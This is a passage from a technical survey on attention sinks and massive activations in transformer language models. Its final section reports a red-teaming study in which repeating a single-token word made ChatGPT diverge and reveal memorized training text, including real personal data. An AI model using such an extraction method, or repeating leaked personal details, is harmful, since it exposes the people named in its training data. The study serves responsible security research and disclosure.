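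The result held in larger models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with the sigmoid. The sigmoid model predicted text slightly worse this time, with a loss of 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

### A proof for heads that act only after a trigger

These experiments don't show whether a softmax model trained some other way could work equally well without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one kind of task it could not.

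The task imitates a head that acts only after a trigger and otherwise does nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in Google's Gemma 7B, which acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the BOS token the rest of the time. In Ran-Milo's version, every text has at least four tokens, starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger at a random position. Each token is a vector. Three of its entries mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and the others hold random content drawn from a continuous distribution, except in the BOS token, which has no content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens from the second up to the trigger itself. At every other position it must output zero. The model's loss is its largest error on any possible text.

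The theorem for a single softmax layer concerns models that come close to a perfect solution. For any small ε and δ there is a loss η such that every model with a loss of at most η satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \text{ except the trigger}.$$

In other words, nearly all the weight must go to the BOS token whenever the head has nothing to do.

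The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an almost perfect model leaves substantial weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it must output zero. The BOS token attends only to itself and must also output zero, so its own value vector has to be close to zero. Now take a text with only the BOS token and one ordinary token so far. The output is zero only if the ordinary token's weight times its value is close to zero too. Extra tokens can only lower a softmax weight, so this product stays close to zero in longer texts, and an ordinary token with substantial weight must have a tiny value.

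But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it computes the average from these values. Consider two texts, each consisting of BOS, an ordinary token with such a tiny value, and a trigger. The texts differ only in one content entry of the middle token. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference in that entry, yet the middle token contributes almost nothing to the model's output in either text. The trigger's own value can't make up for this, because it is the same vector in both texts and can change the output along only one direction, and the content entry can be chosen so that its change doesn't lie along that direction. The model therefore gets at least one of the two texts wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it was almost perfect.

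Without normalization, a model doesn't need a sink. Ran-Milo constructs a layer that sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens after BOS. This layer solves the task exactly and gives the BOS token no weight at any position other than the trigger. Small models trained on 16-token texts behaved as the theory predicts. At non-trigger positions, the softmax model put nearly all its weight on BOS, while the model without normalization put almost none there.

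For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more positions. In a trained softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink. The theorem also covers only attention layers, while a real transformer has feed-forward layers that could cancel a small unwanted output later on. It therefore shows why a head with this kind of task benefits from a sink, but not how many heads in Llama-2 need one. It also assumes a BOS token that carries a marker and has no content. Many of the models above had neither a marker nor a content-free token, but could still identify the first token.

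### The variance account

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could find the first token without a marker. The first token's attention output is a single value vector, whereas later tokens receive averages of several, and averages vary less. An equal average of ten unrelated values, for example, has a tenth of the variance of one value. Li and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B random tokens and found that the variance of attention outputs in an early layer was by far the highest at the first position and dropped sharply after it. In their account, a few neurons in the next feed-forward layer respond to this difference and make the first token's hidden state enormous, which gives it a key that attracts attention.

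They tested the account with two interventions on the finished model. In the first, they changed the mask so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, as the first token does, and left the later tokens' attention unchanged. The token became a new sink. In the second, they left the mask alone and pushed the token's attention output $o$ away from the average output $\mu$ by a factor λ:

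$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o-\mu).$$

The larger Li and colleagues made λ, the more attention the token received. Both interventions also produced sinks in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they multiplied the whole output by λ, and no sink appeared. They conclude that the size of the variance, not the size of the vector, creates the sink.

The control doesn't quite support that conclusion. Multiplying the whole vector by λ raises its variance by a factor of λ², just as the successful intervention does. The only difference is that the control also enlarges the average part of the vector. The sink may therefore depend on how far the output points away from the average, rather than on its variance as such. Results with a fixed first token also suggest this. Li and colleagues used random tokens because a fixed first token has zero variance across texts, yet 74% of heads in Gu and colleagues' model with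 a fixed first token had a sink there.

Text that repeats one token from the very start is a useful test because attention then averages identical values and returns the same value at every position. Gu and colleagues prove that in models with rotary encoding, the repeated tokens therefore have identical hidden states at every layer. They start with the same vector, and attention and the feed-forward layer give the same output for each token. All of them come to look like sinks, and attention spreads over them. On such text, the sink rate of the first token in Llama-2-7B falls from 92% to zero.

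### Where the explanations compete

All three studies found that sinks largely disappear when attention weights no longer have to add up to one. They differ on what causes sinks under that constraint. In Ran-Milo's proof, as in Gu and colleagues' interpretation, a head needs the sink in order to do nothing. Li and colleagues trace the sink to the lack of averaging at the first position, though they regard their account as complementary to explanations based on what a head needs.

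Li and colleagues also trained models of 152 million parameters that kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. This strongly reduced the sink, and the loss, averaged over four runs, fell from 2.78 to 2.74. The result is consistent with the necessity proof, because a head whose output always has a standard size can't output zero. Such a head can't do the trigger task, so it doesn't need a sink. The experiment suggests that small models can manage without heads that switch off by outputting zero.

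Other results are harder to explain by the lack of averaging. When Gu and colleagues fixed the second or third token in training, the sink moved there, even though the first token was still the only one that attended only to itself. In GPT-2 XL, which learns a separate vector for each position, they swapped the first position's vector with a later one, and the sink moved to the later position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also traces that model's sink partly to its position vectors, and notes that each component involved is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Most plausibly, softmax models develop sinks because they need an off state, and the lack of averaging is one of several cues by which training can select the sink token. The lack of averaging is probably the main cue in Llama models when no fixed token is available.

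Softmax may not be the only source of sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applied the 0.3 threshold to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using softmax attention. The first token dominated there too by a comparable measure of each token's influence, especially in the last layers. Ran-Milo, citing other work, states that models of this type have no sinks. The disagreement may be due to how one measures attention in a model that doesn't compute it directly.

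### From small models to large ones

The sink rate in Gu and colleagues' softmax models rose from 18% at 60 million parameters to 45% at 1 billion, and is above 90% in the published Llama models with 7 or 8 billion. The Llama models also trained on far more text, so their higher rate may not be due to size. Of the published model families Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia showed a clear increase with size. However, Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and after training on longer texts, and they report support for both predictions from the Llama 3.1 family and from models they trained themselves.

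Sinks also appear only after some training in other models, but the number of tokens this takes varies. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) observed the same rise during training in a model with the 410-million-parameter Pythia design. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined saved training stages of larger models, counting a head as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much attention as other tokens. The first sinks in Pythia-1B appeared at about 6 billion tokens, compared with 1 to 2 billion in Gu and colleagues' standard model. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only 7% of heads had a sink after 117 billion tokens, but 70% did after 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the data include no stage between these two, so the rise could have taken most of the intervening 147 billion tokens.

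OLMo-1B had formed heads that copy repeated patterns by 23 billion training tokens, long before most of its sinks appeared. Such a head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and has nothing to copy if there isn't one, much like the heads in the necessity proof. This order is consistent with the idea that heads first learn a conditional task and then need a place to direct their attention when the condition isn't met, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

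Xu also found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any stage, and regards this as a property of the architecture. Gemma's apostrophe head is a counterexample, because it is in the first layer and attends to the BOS token by default. A BOS token has its own learned vector, which a first-layer head can detect directly. Xu's test texts consisted of random tokens with no distinctive first token, so a model with rotary encoding needs a layer or more of processing to identify which token came first.

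## How trained models build the sink and what it does for them

In a trained model, a few entries of the sink token's hidden state are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at their layer. In one short text given to Llama-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in such a layer qualify, and they always fall in the same two entries of the vector. In Llama-2-70B, some massive activations exceed 15,000.

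Which tokens carry the large values depends on the model. In Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break does as well, and in Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, so do other punctuation marks and words of little meaning, such as "and" or "of". But *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B, the large values appear on the first full stop and not on the first token when the input has no BOS token. Adding one moves them from the full stop to the BOS token.

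### Setting the large values to zero and to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear, and running the rest of the model as usual. They set the values to zero in one version and to their average over 100 texts in the other. The table gives perplexity on PG-19 and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

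| Intervention | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.57 | 68.95% | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 8.59 | 68.94% | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Setting them to zero reduced both models' accuracy to about the level of guessing, while zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. In Llama-2-13B, zeroing just two numbers per text raises perplexity about as much as evicting the first tokens did in Xiao and colleagues' test of the same model, where perplexity reached 5,158. The two tests differ in too many ways for this match to mean much on its own, but it suggests that the cached first token matters to Llama-2 mainly because of what these two numbers produce.

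Setting the values to their mean did almost no harm, so whatever their function, they don't need to vary with the text. They hardly vary anyway; for example, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

### The layer that writes them

Massive activations appear abruptly. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw them appear in full at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B and layer 4 of Llama-2-13B, then stay almost constant until the last few layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, report the same pattern across model families and examine Qwen3-4B, where the jump happens at layer 7. Before layer 7, the first token's values are similar in size to those of other tokens. There, the normalization step before the feed-forward layer enlarges these values more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward layer then makes them hundreds of times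 larger. Attention sinks begin in the next layer.

"A single layer" is slightly too neat. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found one such layer in most of the Llama and Qwen models they examined, but two in Qwen2.5-7B. They also worked out how the layer produces such large numbers. In these models, the feed-forward layer multiplies two projections of the hidden state together. In the layer that writes the large values, both projections respond to nearly the same direction *s*, so their product is close to a square. For an affected entry *k* and a normalized hidden state *h*,

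$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 .$$

Doubling the match with *s* therefore quadruples the output. All affected entries share the same *s* and differ only in the constant $\lambda_k$, so they rise together in fixed proportions. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which removes the spike before the model predicts the next token.

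The first token matches *s* because it attends only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text, and training can make that transformation point its vector toward *s*. This works for almost any first token. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 tokens first, 31,887 developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks undergo a similar transformation because they attend strongly to themselves in early layers, wherever they appear. According to Yona and colleagues, a repeated word can also activate the neurons that write the massive activations. This account depends on the direction of the first token's vector, not its variance, so it is consistent with models whose first token is always the same.

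### From large values to a high attention score

Before each attention layer, a model such as Llama-2 rescales every hidden state to a standard length. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, the formula for a vector with *d* entries is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

In Llama-2-7B, each token's vector has *d* = 4,096 entries. If an ordinary token's entries are all about 0.2 in size, the vector's length is 12.8, and after normalization every entry is about 1 in size. If two of the entries instead have the typical values 2,557 and −1,507, the length is about 2,970. Normalization then turns those two entries into roughly 55 and −32 and shrinks all the others to about 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token from the attention layer's input, so the layer receives nearly the same vector whichever word comes first.

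The sink's key is then nearly constant too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys typically vary along only one or two of the 128 dimensions each head has in these models. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys, and those heads have a sink. This explanation requires a head to have enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the rest. To test that, the researchers trained models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama design on 100 billion tokens and varied the number of dimensions in the keys. The sink rate rose steadily from 4.1% with 8 dimensions to 46.0% with the usual 128.

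A sink can also form without massive activations. The table shows what happened when they changed only the normalization in the same design.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
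| A bounded function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Training with different normalization reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41, while the sink rate stayed about the same or rose. None of these models predicted text worse than the standard one. Llama-2 collapses without its massive activations because it learned to use them, but a model trained with different normalization forms its sinks another way.

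Shi and colleagues partially reduced the sink by masking some of the entries that normalization amplifies most in the sink token's input to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.3% on the knowledge test MMLU and from 86.7% to 87.5% on harder science questions. They conclude that models need the sink but rely on it too rigidly. Gains this small are weak evidence for that conclusion, although they do suggest that a somewhat weaker sink does no harm.

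### How GPT-2 builds its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces the sink to particular parameters in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. This model differs from Llama in two relevant ways. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, and it adds a constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. The attention score, before division by the usual constant, is therefore a sum of two parts:

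$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_Q)\cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j .$$

The second part doesn't depend on *i*, the attending token. If the first token's key points in the direction of $b_Q$, every later token gives it a high score regardless of content.

The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position one into a signal with extreme values in three entries. The matrices that compute keys in later layers have unusually large weights for those entries, arranged so that the key for position one lines up with the query bias. The keys for all other positions have negative alignment with that bias.

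The study then intervened on each part of this chain, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. Without intervention, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token an average of 56.3% of their attention over layers 4 to 11. The table shows how much of that remained after each intervention.

| Intervention | Share of the original attention |
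|---|---|
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 6.2% |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point instead | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme entries | 65.2% |
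| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 100.0% |

There is very strong evidence that the sink depends on the first token's position. The token's identity is irrelevant, and the sink almost disappears when the token loses its position signal. The two swaps show that later layers use the processed signal rather than the raw one.

The other two components matter less than the study implies by calling each one necessary. With the query bias set to zero, the first token still received about 25% of the attention, compared with about 3% under an even spread. Zeroing the three key weights removed only a third of the sink. The study acknowledges that there must be secondary contributors. Skipping every feed-forward layer also reveals little about the first one in particular, because it disables most of the model.

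The main conclusion of the GPT-2 study is that no component of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Llama has no query bias, some models have no position encoding, and some have no feed-forward layers, yet all of them develop sinks. The attention-only version of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model had a sink rate of 73.9%, well above the standard version's. A repair aimed at one component may therefore do nothing in another architecture. The fact that models develop sinks in such different ways also suggests that sinks are useful to them, though the GPT-2 study makes no claim about what the use is.

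### A way for a head to do nothing

The most common explanation is that a sink lets an attention head switch off. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, described earlier, for example, Barbero and colleagues found that the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code, but whose attention concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia articles.

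If sinks exist to keep heads quiet, then taking the sink away from a head should hurt prediction more than removing the head. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) made roughly this comparison in Mistral-7B by spreading a head's attention to the sink evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. At the layers tested, this hurt prediction more than setting the head's output to zero. Without a sink, the heads added noise that outweighed whatever they contribute when active. This is also direct evidence for the earlier explanation that window attention fails because idle heads start to add averages of irrelevant tokens.

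In some models, however, a head that attends to the sink still adds something to the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to Llama-2-7B's attention output from that of the other tokens and found that it was nearly the same vector at every position and for different texts. The model may use this nearly constant vector, but it doesn't have to, because the small models that Gu and colleagues gave a sink with a value of exactly zero predicted text just as well.

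Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that attention weights alone can't settle what a sink does. They distinguish sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that broadcast, meaning that they send the same useful vector to many tokens. If a sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then the sink's value must satisfy

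$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention weight and the output is zero, the sink's value can be at most about 5% as long as the longest value. A broadcasting sink has a value of ordinary length. The researchers found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. In its early and middle layers, most sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length, and replacing those values with zero changed little. In deeper layers, many sinks had values of normal length, and removing their contribution changed the result.

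Broadcasting is less plausible for the first token in a language model's input. The causal mask keeps that token from gathering information from later tokens, so it can only broadcast a constant. DINOv2 has no causal mask, so a sink there can gather information from the whole image before broadcasting it. In a language model, a sink on a later full stop could in principle summarize the preceding sentence, but if the sink has massive activations, normalization erases most of the summary before attention uses it.

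In their survey, Su and colleagues consider the do-nothing view well supported because it explains several observations, including the short value vectors and the preference for punctuation. They add that it doesn't yet explain how attention scores and values come to reinforce each other during training, or why sinks sometimes form away from the start of the sequence.

### A way to limit mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks protect the model as a whole. Every attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens. Over many layers, this averaging can make all the vectors alike, until the model can no longer distinguish the tokens, which they call over-mixing. A sink slows this process because attention to the first token leaves less attention for mixing the others.

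They express this as a limit on how strongly token *i*'s initial vector can influence token *j*'s vector after *L* layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i} .$$

Influence can travel from *i* to *j* by many paths, each passing through some token *k* in each layer. Each step contributes a factor $\bar\alpha$, the total attention weight over all heads plus a small term for the vector that a token carries over from the previous layer. The constant *C* bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in every head, the weights among ordinary tokens shrink to a tenth of what they would otherwise be, and a path that uses attention twice contributes a hundredth as much. More layers, more heads and longer texts add terms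 to the sum, so the theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. However, the formula is only an upper limit, and it ignores how changing a token affects the attention weights.

To observe the effect, researchers gave Gemma 7B a paragraph calling Shakespeare the "greatest" writer in English, then changed that word to "best" and compared the hidden states. With the BOS token, the effect of the change stayed fairly contained. Without it, attention became much smoother and the change affected far more of the other tokens' hidden states. In another test, prompts asked Gemma to add up more and more numbers. The tokens' final vectors stayed further apart with the BOS token than without it, and this difference grew as the prompts got longer.

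As predicted, larger models in the Llama 3.1 family have a higher share of sink heads. Barbero and colleagues used a strict threshold, counting only heads that give the BOS token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46.0% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73.5% with 70 billion and 78.3% (about 12,600 of 16,128 heads) with 405 billion. The prediction about length also held in models of 120 million parameters that they trained. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had practically no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, even though all reached similar losses.

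We would also expect both trends if sinks let heads do nothing. A model with 16,000 heads can have many specialized heads that are rarely needed, and a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens over which an idle head would otherwise spread its attention.

### Running a model without its BOS token

Barbero and colleagues also asked whether the BOS token itself matters. They trained models of 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with different rules for placing special tokens, and tested the models with and without BOS at the start. The first two rows come from models that could attend across document boundaries, and the third comes from a model that could attend only within a document.

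| BOS during training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without | Loss with BOS | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Always the first token | 90.8% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| At the start of each document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

(For the model that never saw a BOS token, the researchers put its end-of-text token in that place.)

When the BOS token was removed, the model trained with one always in first position lost its sink completely. No other token replaced it, and perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. In the model trained with BOS tokens only as document markers, many heads used the ordinary first token as a sink instead, and the loss hardly changed. The result closely parallels Xiao and colleagues' models with a learnable sink token, which also became far more fragile than the ordinary one.

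It also casts doubt on the Gemma experiment. If Gemma depends on its BOS token as the second model does, removing the token breaks the model, and the effect of a changed word may spread further in a broken model for many reasons besides the loss of a limit on mixing. The comparison shows that mixing increases when the sink disappears, but it doesn't show that the sink's purpose is to limit mixing.

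### Why tokens don't simply attend to themselves

The two accounts overlap, since a head that outputs nothing also mixes nothing. They differ on heads in which each token attends only to itself. Such a head would prevent over-mixing as well as a sink does, because it mixes no information between tokens, but it still adds something to the hidden state. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) use this difference to compare the accounts in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*.

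They first confirm one part of Barbero and colleagues' argument, that over-mixing is a real risk in trained models. In theory, spreading attention more evenly need not make tokens more alike, because each head also multiplies the values by a learned matrix. If that matrix reinforces what distinguishes a token from the others, averaging weakens the reinforcement and makes the tokens more similar, but if it cancels those differences, averaging can keep the tokens apart. In measurements on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B, roughly half of the heads met the condition that guarantees more similarity, and few met the opposite condition. Replacing the real attention weights with even ones made the tokens markedly more alike.

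But it doesn't explain why the attention goes to the first token. Heads that put at least 40% of their attention on the current token make up 9.5% of the heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, so sinks are far more common, at least in Llama. But Súkeník and colleagues prove that a head has to use a sink to output exactly zero. Their proof covers heads that copy information from some tokens and stay idle on others. It assumes that the BOS token's value is zero and that the hidden states meet certain geometric conditions, which they find to hold in real models. Ran-Milo's proof reached a similar conclusion, but Súkeník and colleagues point out that it assumes any pair of tokens found somewhere in a text can also occur right after the BOS token. Their own proof doesn't need that assumption.

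They also argue that a sink is cheaper to learn. In a simplified case with *T* unrelated tokens after the BOS token, the cost of the query and key weights under weight decay is proportional to

$$\sqrt{T+1}\ \text{ for a sink}, \qquad T+1\ \text{ for attention to oneself}.$$

For 1,023 tokens, that is 32 compared with 1,024. A sink only requires weights that pick out one token, while self-attention requires weights that distinguish every token from every other. This fits the finding that moderate weight decay encourages sinks. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the sink rate fell from 46.0% to 33.8% without weight decay. A third of the heads still had a sink, so weight decay can't be the only reason sinks form.

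On balance, the do-nothing account is better supported. It explains why the sink's value is so small, which over-mixing alone doesn't require, and why heads in Mistral-7B do more harm without a sink than when they are switched off. Limiting the spread of information is probably a benefit of having many idle heads, but there is weaker evidence that training produces sinks for that reason. Results from Li and colleagues' models, whose heads couldn't output zero, also favor the do-nothing account. Those models mostly lost their sinks, even though attending to the first token would still have limited mixing. However, they were small, and over-mixing should matter most in much deeper models.

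## Asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever

Researchers learned how attention sinks form by training their own models or changing the internals of published ones. The breakdown under repetition became known through a study of ChatGPT, where outsiders could only send prompts and read the output. The study therefore couldn't establish a cause, but it produced several measurements that any explanation has to fit.

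Milad Nasr noticed the effect by chance on July 11, 2023, while working on an unrelated paper. ChatGPT behaved oddly when a prompt told it to say "poem" several times, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the post that announced the results. The team understood what they had found only on July 31, when they compared the output with the Pile and found long passages that appeared in both. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, gave the company the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a fix, and published on November 28.

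Nasr and colleagues mention several people who independently came across the same behavior in early August 2023 but did not realize that some of the output was training data. Security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox had noticed something similar that April. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that long runs of repeated characters made OpenAI's chat models ignore their instructions and write nonsense. The engineers thought the models had made this text up. Recognizing the output as training data required a large body of text to compare it with.

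### Checking the output against nine terabytes of text

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute. They merged four of the largest public collections for training language models (the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) and removed duplicate documents, which left 9 terabytes of text. They counted ChatGPT's output as memorized wherever at least 50 consecutive tokens also appeared in this collection.

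The researchers used a suffix array because reading through 9 terabytes of text for every passage would have taken far too long. A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". A program can search the list by halving the remaining range at each step, so about 43 steps are enough for 9 trillion characters. The list took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches, including those for the other models in the study, took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores.

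This check misses any training text that isn't in the four collections. To estimate how much it misses, the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 on the web, while the automatic check had found only 70. The hand search also accepted nearly verbatim copies, which explains part of the difference. Even so, the study's counts of memorized text are probably well below the true numbers.

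The hand search is a better guide to how much memorized text is missing than the researchers' other estimate, because a web search covers kinds of text that none of the four collections includes. For the other estimate, they calculated from how matches grew with the size of the collection that doubling it would reveal only about 20% more memorized text. That assumes the added text would resemble the existing text, but the source of the text seems to matter at least as much as the amount. RefinedWeb, at about a terabyte, contained fewer of ChatGPT's memorized passages than the Pile, which is less than half as large.

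### What ChatGPT recited

For comparison, Nasr and colleagues first tried a standard method that works on base models, in which they supply five random tokens from Wikipedia and let the model continue. Since a chat model doesn't simply continue a text, they asked ChatGPT to write out the five tokens and then go on. ChatGPT appeared to reveal almost nothing by this test. Only 0.02% of its 50 million tokens of output belonged to a copied sequence of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.031% for OPT-1.3B, a small and fairly weak open model.

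When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, the rate was about 150 times higher, or roughly 3% of tokens. The announcement gives a rate of over 5% for the most productive set-up. Even at that rate, most of what ChatGPT wrote after it stopped repeating was not a detectable copy of anything. In a transcript the researchers published, ChatGPT repeats "book" and then produces run-together reviews of fantasy novels. Much of the text makes little sense. For example, one review describes a heroine torn between a man called Fowler and a soldier called Fowler. Some passages match text on the web word for word, such as a list of the books by the novelist Holly Black.

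The baseline for the factor of 150 was itself an attempt to extract training data, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT recited in ordinary conversation, although the paper describes it as ChatGPT "behaving properly". The baseline is also so small that a slight error in it would change the factor a great deal. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, reports a rate of 0.08% for 1,000 outputs from similar prompts, which would put the factor nearer 40. However, only about three of those outputs contained any copied text, so the figure from 50 million tokens is more reliable.

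With $200 worth of queries, the researchers obtained over 10,000 different memorized strings. The 2025 version puts the count at 27,171, at a cost of less than a cent per string. More than 93% of the strings appeared only once, so a few repeated passages don't account for the total. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000.

The strings included paragraphs from novels, whole poems such as "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, bibliographies, fragments of JavaScript, copyright notices and alphabetical lists of countries. One string was a bitcoin address, whose random characters the model is very unlikely to have produced by chance. ChatGPT sometimes merged two similar texts, such as two common software licenses.

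Some of the text identified real people. Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers, addresses, names and birthdays, and checked each candidate against their 9-terabyte collection. They found memorized personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data rather than details ChatGPT had invented.

That category is broad, though. It also covers fax numbers, web addresses and social media accounts, many of which may belong to businesses. The researchers write of dozens of identifiable individuals, while 16.9% of 15,000 is more than 2,500 outputs. A narrower search in the 2025 version found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. It relied on software that recognizes typical patterns, and the researchers warn that such software makes mistakes. (The figure 16.9% appears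 in the 2025 version too, but there it is the share of copied tokens in the output of a ChatGPT model after further training, which has nothing to do with personal data.)

### How much more could come out

Since nearly every memorized string was new, a larger budget would clearly have produced more of them. To estimate how many, Nasr and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to observe, the Good–Turing estimator. In its simplest form, the chance that the next observation is something new is

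$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations so far and $N_1$ is the number of things observed exactly once. If 93% of the different strings appeared once, 4% twice and the rest a few times each, the next memorized string has a chance of somewhat over 80% of being new. A simulation can then draw a new or an old string with the estimated probabilities, update the counts and draw again. Run far enough, it predicted that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences.

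The researchers advise against relying on this number. On GPT-Neo 6B, an open model from which they could collect far more data, the estimator's results were much too low until they had extracted about 500 million sequences, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

Their other, much higher estimate assumes that ChatGPT would run out of new memorized strings at the same pace as GPT-Neo 6B. The total would then be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. (The sequences overlap, so a memorized passage of 100 tokens counts as 51 of them.) Reports of the study often repeat the gigabyte figure, but the assumption behind it is weak. In the same study, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia at first produced new memorized text faster than GPT-Neo 6B and later fell behind it, so the early pace of one model is little help in predicting when another will run out. The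 estimate is also a few hundred times larger than the several megabytes the researchers extracted for $200. It is safe to conclude that ChatGPT had memorized far more than they extracted, but the total is unknown.

### One-token words and longer words

In these experiments, Nasr and colleagues found that only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge, that is, repeat the word for a while and then write something else. When the word had several tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so wouldn't be productive.

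Whether a word is a single token can depend on whether a space precedes it. Breitenbach and Wood give the example of "accomplishment", which is one token in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a preceding space and three tokens without one. A person reading the prompt would see no relevant difference between words that trigger the failure and words that don't.

To see how the failure sets in, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigns to another repeat, using 40 different words. They ran the measurements on the related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI disclosed probabilities for that model but not for ChatGPT. For one-token words, the probability of another repeat was still about 90% after roughly 250 repeats, then fell rapidly to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. It must have been much closer to 100%, because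 with a 1% chance of stopping at every token, most runs would end within a hundred tokens.

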